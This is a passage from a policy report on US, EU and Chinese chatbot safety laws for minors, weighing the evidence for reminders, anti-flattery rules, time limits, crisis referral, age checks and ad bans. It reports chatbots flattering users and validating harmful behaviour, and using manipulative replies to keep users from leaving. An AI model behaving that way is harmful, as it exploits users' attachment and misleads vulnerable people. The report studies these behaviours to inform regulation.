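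A trial would improve this evidence even if the plaintiff lost. The company would have to hand over relevant records, its employees would testify under oath, and each side could question the other's experts about the whole transcript and the person's medical history. The court would then decide whether the chatbot probably contributed to one death. The verdict would not show how common such deaths are, and many of the current cases concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since removed from ChatGPT.

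The company's records may be more useful than the verdict. If its own tests had shown that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, that would matter to everyone who used that version, including people who never sued. Settlements usually keep such records private, and the one in *Garcia* probably will too.

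## Safeguards and laws, and whether they work

American states are passing chatbot laws before better evidence is available. By the end of July 2026, more than 30 states had considered almost 100 chatbot bills that year, and 16 had passed one, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission. The commission says lawmakers must weigh the risks of doing nothing against those of "untested policy solutions".

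Most of the remedies are untested. Researchers have tested only one of the main ones in randomised trials with real users: making chatbots less warm or less flattering. Companies have introduced crisis alerts, time limits and age restrictions, but have published little evidence on whether these helped users. The argument for most other remedies is only that they seem likely to work.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. California's SB 243 followed and was the first such law with protections specifically for minors, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. On 10 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed 13 bills on children's safety online (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the main chatbot bill, SB 1119,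 known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2026, with a unanimous vote in the Assembly, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

| Law or proposal | Timing | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | Reminders, crisis referral |
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Crisis referral, extra reminders for known minors |
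| California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Most duties start on 1 July 2027 | For minors: time limits, less human-like behaviour, crisis response, limits on ads |
| New York's S. 9051-B | Passed by the legislature, would start on 1 January 2027 | For minors: no human-like or flattering features |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Adopted in 2024 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| China's draft measures on human-like AI | Published in December 2025 | Reminders, easy exit, human help in a crisis |

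Both California laws define a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship. This could include ChatGPT and Gemini, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a June draft of Adam's Law. Bots used only for customer service or office work are exempt.

### Reminders that the user is talking to a machine

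New York requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. It must appear at the start of an interaction, though this opening notice is not required more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025)). The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from companies that break the law, but users cannot sue (Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*).

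California's rule is narrower. *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (AGORA, 2025) requires reminders every three hours that the chatbot is AI only for users the company knows to be minors, and these must also suggest a break. Adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. The European Union's disclosure rule has a similar exception when it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI.

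Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, argues that people know a chatbot is AI but gradually start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts this (Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*). This is reasonable, but nobody appears to have published a trial of such reminders. The existing evidence is discouraging, since the participants who became attached to a warm chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew it was a machine.

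The three-hour interval is also long compared with typical use. If Claypool's figure for average daily use of Character.AI is right, most of its users will rarely see a second notice, and OpenAI says few teenagers use ChatGPT for that long without a break.

Reminders could still help people who mistake a chatbot for a human, such as a small child with a talking toy. They are less useful for someone who believes the chatbot is a conscious machine, because "you are not communicating with a human" is consistent with that belief. Companies could easily test the New York rule by comparing how users' habits changed there and in neighbouring states after November 2025, unless they introduced the reminders everywhere at once.

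California will apparently not require companies to give minors periodic reminders in the first half of 2027. In CalChamber's *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), business groups complained that an early draft of Adam's Law overlapped with SB 243. The final law, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, repeals SB 243's special duties towards minors. The repeal has no delayed starting date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties start on 1 July.

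### Less human-like and less flattering behaviour

Adam's Law goes beyond labels and restricts how a chatbot behaves towards children. Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent it from:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
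- giving praise that is out of proportion to the context

New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) would go further by prohibiting companies from offering minors a chatbot that flatters them, implies a personal relationship or presents its replies as personal opinions. The bill would cover almost any general-purpose assistant. If a 15-year-old asked which of two essays was better, the chatbot could say that one had a clearer argument, but perhaps not that it preferred that essay.

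This remedy has the best evidence. Adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial became less attached to colder chatbots, and children in Kim and colleagues' experiment felt less close to an openly non-human one. Evidence also suggests that flattery itself does harm. The Assembly committee cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* (2026), in which AI validated users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often on average than people did. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more convinced that they were right.

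These experiments support the claims that a less human-like chatbot would reduce attachment and that a less flattering one would give better advice. They do not show that either change would improve mental health, and warmth had no measurable effect on mental health in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Cheng and colleagues measured how willing people were to make up with someone, but not whether they did.

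One objection is that "excessive praise" is too vague to enforce. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, tells lawmakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy". The June draft of Adam's Law covered validation only if its main purpose or effect was to increase engagement and it was likely to impair the user's autonomy. That would have been hard to prove, and the final wording requires only that praise be out of proportion. A regulator could check this by sending a chatbot one strong and one weak essay many times and comparing the praise. If the chatbot called both essays "brilliant", that would be evidence that its praise was out of proportion.

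A more serious problem is that banning only excessive warmth could backfire, because participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew most attached to moderately warm chatbots.

Both states would also restrict chatbots' memory. Adam's Law turns off a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default for children, with looser rules for those aged 16 and over and an exemption for information needed for the child's safety. New York's bill would bar chatbots from using personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago, so a chatbot could not ask a teenager on Thursday about an exam they mentioned on Monday.

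The New York rule on chatbot memory seems poorly designed. It has no explicit exception for safety, so a chatbot might have to ignore that a girl had talked about suicide the previous evening. The evidence for restricting memory is also weak, since doing so made almost no difference in Kirk and colleagues' short trial with adults.

An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*). The final law does not include this requirement. Adam's Law does not include a similar ban either, although a privacy group asked for one.

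### Breaks and session limits

From July 2027, Adam's Law will limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day across a company's companion chatbots. It will also turn off push notifications, which companies can use to bring people back. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

Other safeguards are milder. Character.AI has introduced screen-time notifications, and Meta lets parents set daily time limits on teenagers' AI chats. China's draft measures would require a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use.

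The closest evidence on whether time limits would help is Zhao and colleagues' trial, in which giving up AI assistants completely for two weeks reduced adults' loneliness. Nobody has shown that cutting a teenager's use of companion chatbots from four hours a day to two would have the same effect. A limit also would not prevent harm from a few short conversations, which is what Mathias Habib's father alleges.

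Ambrose opposes regulating time at all, and the objection has some merit. If ChatGPT is legally a companion chatbot, an hour spent practising French with it counts as much towards the two-hour limit as an hour with a simulated boyfriend. The limit should have little effect on most teenagers, because OpenAI says their average use of ChatGPT is far below it. Those who exceed it include the compulsive users critics worry about, but also teenagers with a large project due the next day. A parent can raise the limit, but a 17-year-old whose parents never link an account has to keep to it.

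The limit is also easy to avoid. It applies to each company separately, so a teenager with three apps could chat for six hours. Adam's Law does not specify how long a break must last before a new session begins, so a user who reaches the one-hour limit could resume after a brief interruption.

A narrower approach would protect users when they try to leave. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues showed that manipulative replies to a goodbye keep adults talking, which is causal evidence for restricting them. Adam's Law requires companies to prevent chatbots from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return often. "Please don't leave" would break that rule. It is less clear whether the most effective tactic in the experiments, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", would also break it. China's stronger draft rule would forbid companies to obstruct a user's exit from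 an emotional companion and require the service to stop promptly when the user asks to leave.

### Crisis referral and alerts to parents

California and New York both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service (National Law Review's *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions*). These rules protect adults as well as minors. The idea is that a user may tell only the chatbot, so it should direct them to someone who can act.

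If a company determines that a child is in "credible and imminent" danger, Adam's Law also requires it either to notify a linked parent, provided this does not put the child at risk of serious harm, or to give the child a quick way to contact a crisis line. News reports, including Lecher's, describe this as a requirement to alert parents, but notifying a parent is compulsory, where practicable, only if the company knows that the child has seriously self-harmed or died because of the conversations.

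The stricter June draft would have required an alert within 12 hours whenever a linked account showed a substantial risk of harm. The final version should produce fewer false alarms, but it may miss a child who is getting steadily worse but doesn't seem to be in immediate danger. It also requires companies to tell children when they notify a parent, which is fairer to the children but may lead some to confide in another chatbot next time.

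Companies added some safeguards without waiting for these laws. OpenAI introduced parental alerts after the Raines sued it, and Snap began showing mental health resources in searches on related topics. Independent tests found failures in OpenAI's alerts and in ChatGPT's referrals to help. The tests measured whether the safeguards operated, which is a lower standard than whether they helped. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT repeatedly referred Adam Raine to help, yet the conversations continued.

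China's draft rules would require a human to take over some conversations in which a user appears to be at risk of self-harm. Help would then not depend on a distressed person phoning a stranger, but the measure would be expensive and intrusive. If OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning among its users is right, a company of its size would need enough staff to handle well over a million cases a week.

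From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they made, and the state must publish the figures. Like OpenAI's own figures on helpline referrals, these will be hard to interpret without a count of missed cases, which the law does not require.

### Age assurance

Every rule for minors depends on knowing which users are minors. JCOTS distinguishes three methods: asking for a date of birth, estimating age from behaviour, and verifying age with a document such as a driving licence. Asking is private, but users can easily lie. Checking a document is more reliable, but it can link a person's legal name to their most intimate conversations. Estimating age falls between the two in both privacy and reliability.

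In an invented example, a chatbot has one million users, including 100,000 minors. Its age-detection software correctly flags 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It therefore flags 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the people flagged are adults who must prove their age or accept a restricted version. The other 10,000 minors pass as adults. The company can catch more of them by lowering the threshold for flagging users, but more adults will then have to show identification.

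In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million, partly because Replika had not verified users' ages, although Luka said it excluded minors. The fine gives other companies a reason to check ages, but it is not evidence that age checks make children safer.

California's approach avoids much of the privacy problem because a chatbot company can learn a user's age group without learning who the user is. Starting in 2027, a parent who sets up a child's phone or computer can enter the child's age. The device then tells apps only whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. A law signed with Adam's Law expands and revises this system.

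If the device doesn't provide the age, the company must use another method set out in California law. It can instead skip age checks and treat everyone as a child. Adults would then face the one-hour and two-hour limits until the company actually knew they were adults, so few companies that depend on adult customers will choose this option, despite its appeal for privacy.

Ambrose opposes compulsory age checks for all users and proposes a "child flag" instead. A parent would turn it on once for each device, and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for it. This is close to California's system, and CalChamber welcomed Adam's Law's use of device signals because companies would not have to build a second system. The privacy argument is therefore much stronger against some other proposals, such as the GUARD Act. As introduced, this US Senate bill would require chatbot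 companies to verify every user's age, and typing in a date of birth would not be enough.

New York's bill would require companies to offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies would also have to delete the information immediately after the check, unless the law requires them to keep it. Deletion reduces the risk of a leak, but users have to trust companies to do it.

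Device signals have weaknesses too. A child may borrow an adult's laptop, and some parents will enter the wrong age to avoid arguments. With any method, the more a company restricts its teenage version, the more reason teenagers have to get around the age check.

### Closing companions to minors

Some companies and lawmakers would rather exclude minors than make companion chatbots safer for them. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It first limited them to two hours a day, then closed the feature to them in late November. They could still create stories and videos with its characters in other ways. The company was facing several lawsuits from families when it announced the change.

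The GUARD Act would impose such a ban on AI companions throughout the United States. California came close to one in 2025 with AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors any companion that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. Governor Newsom vetoed it because it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban", according to the Assembly committee. His fear was reasonable, because no company can guarantee that a language model will never produce a certain kind of reply. In 2026 he signed a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16.

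Unlike a list of forbidden behaviours, a ban protects children from dangers that nobody has thought to test for. But Character.AI has not published evidence on what happened to the teenagers it excluded. Some may have returned to their friends, while others may have moved to ChatGPT or an app with weaker safeguards. The grief of Replika users in 2023 suggests that some were also distressed. Character.AI may have reduced this distress by closing access gradually, though a few weeks is a short time to end a year-long relationship.

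Ambrose's main objection is that bans cut children off from useful tools. This is more convincing for general-purpose assistants, which most teenagers use for information and schoolwork, than for an app that offers a virtual girlfriend. But lawmakers cannot easily ban one without the other. JCOTS concludes that the distinction makes little sense for policy, because the same technology and features create the risks in both. Adam Raine used ChatGPT, and the girl called Emma in court papers used Google's AI Mode, so a ban limited to products sold as companions would have helped neither of them. A ban that covered ChatGPT and AI Mode would also take away tools that teenagers use for schoolwork.

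The case for excluding children is strongest for toys and romantic characters, because children lose the least there. Evidence on what excluded users turn to instead would make it stronger. A company could gather some by ending access to its companion chatbots for one randomly chosen group of teenagers at a time, a few months apart, and surveying all the groups throughout.

### Banning ads to minors

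An advertising ban is meant to remove a reason for companies to keep children talking and to collect what they reveal. The Youth AI Privacy Act, also a bill in the US Senate, would ban all chatbot advertising to minors. OpenAI already withholds ads from accounts it identifies as belonging to minors.

Adam's Law is less strict. It allows labelled ads based on the child's age, rough location, device and any interest in products or services the child expresses during the session. It prohibits companies from using a child's personal information to target ads in a conversation, selling that information, or choosing ads based on the child's activity on other sites. A child who tells a chatbot that she wants new trainers could see an ad for trainers, but the law would stop the company from choosing an ad based on what she said last month about hating her body.

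It also addresses in-app purchases, which let a company profit from a child's attachment more directly than ads do. Companies must take steps to prevent chatbots from asking for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship", such as by telling a 13-year-old that the chatbot will be lonely unless he buys it a new outfit.

No study has tested whether any of these rules changes how a chatbot behaves or how long children use it. Since companies have other reasons to pursue engagement, a ban would probably do little to reduce attachment. It is more likely to protect children from persuasion by a chatbot they regard as a friend.

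Ambrose advises against banning targeted ads and would require companies to disclose paid content instead. Disclosure protects children less than a ban would, because they may not understand that even a labeled recommendation can be an ad. Critics of a ban can also argue that ads pay for free access. But companies that already show no ads to minors would lose little from a ban on targeting them, at least for now.

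### Regulating design or content

JCOTS recommends that lawmakers regulate a chatbot's design features instead of the content of its replies. It associates four of these features with emotional harm: sycophancy, features that make a chatbot seem human, techniques that prolong conversations, and weak ways of disengaging. A chatbot writes a new reply each time, and even its developers cannot predict exactly what it will say, so a list of forbidden replies will always have gaps. However, a company directly controls notifications, memory and session length.

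The commission acknowledges that there is little evidence that these features cause harm across the population. It recommends acting anyway because, with social media, companies' voluntary promises mostly failed, evidence came too late, and a lack of public data delayed intervention. It also wants legislatures to review the effects of their laws afterwards.

Ambrose draws the opposite lesson from social media, arguing that lawmakers are copying age checks, time limits and bans that failed there, and that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules that burdens companies without protecting children. ITIF, which technology companies help to fund, would rely mainly on parental controls, better-informed users, rules for conversations about suicide, and more research.

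Both sides want more research and would let families adjust settings. They disagree mostly about what should happen when parents do nothing. Many young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell nobody, and parents cannot set limits on a product they don't know their child is using. This is a good argument for protective defaults, though it doesn't establish which limits to set.

The distinction between design and content is also less clear than JCOTS's recommendation implies. A rule that notifications be switched off concerns design, but forbidding a chatbot to tell a child "I missed you" restricts what it can say, and American courts are suspicious of laws that restrict speech based on its content.

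The Assembly committee's staff argue that such rules can survive a First Amendment challenge. They cite Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken when an AI system rather than a person chooses what to express. For example, nobody at OpenAI decides to tell a particular child that she is brilliant. But a company that carefully trains a model to express certain views may be speaking through it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom the staff also cite, thinks that AI itself has no right to free speech but that restricting its output could still violate people's rights. Character.AI made this second argument in *Garcia*.

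The staff also argue that the bill mostly covers "abhorrent content" that an adult would be liable for saying to a child. That fits encouraging suicide, but an adult who flatters a child breaks no law. The rules against flattery and claims of emotion therefore seem more vulnerable to a legal challenge than those on self-harm or time limits. If a court struck down the flattery and emotion rules, the rest of Adam's Law would remain in force, because the legislature made its provisions severable.

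A White House executive order discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws but makes an exception for child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors for that reason. JCOTS also found documented harm among adults. Adults in New York and California are entitled to crisis referral and some notices, but most of the stronger protections apply only to people under 18.

### Will anyone find out whether the laws work?

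In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test companion chatbots, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. The inquiry gathers information and does not accuse the companies of breaking the law. It could reveal what the companies measure, which outsiders have mostly had to infer from leaks and lawsuits.

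California will also require outside audits under Adam's Law. Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and independent auditors must begin checking their compliance by 2029. Companies that break the law face penalties of up to $5,000 for each affected child, or $15,000 if the violation was intentional. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue over many violations.

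The public will learn little from the audits. Companies have to publish only a high-level summary, and the full reports stay confidential even if the attorney general obtains them. The June draft would have let qualified researchers study anonymised data from the audits, but the final law does not.

Companies with annual revenue below $500 million need no audit before 2032. That probably exempts most makers of companion apps until then, including several whose chatbots most often tried to stop users from leaving. Auditors will begin with the largest companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. These companies have most of the teenage users, but companionship is a small part of their business.
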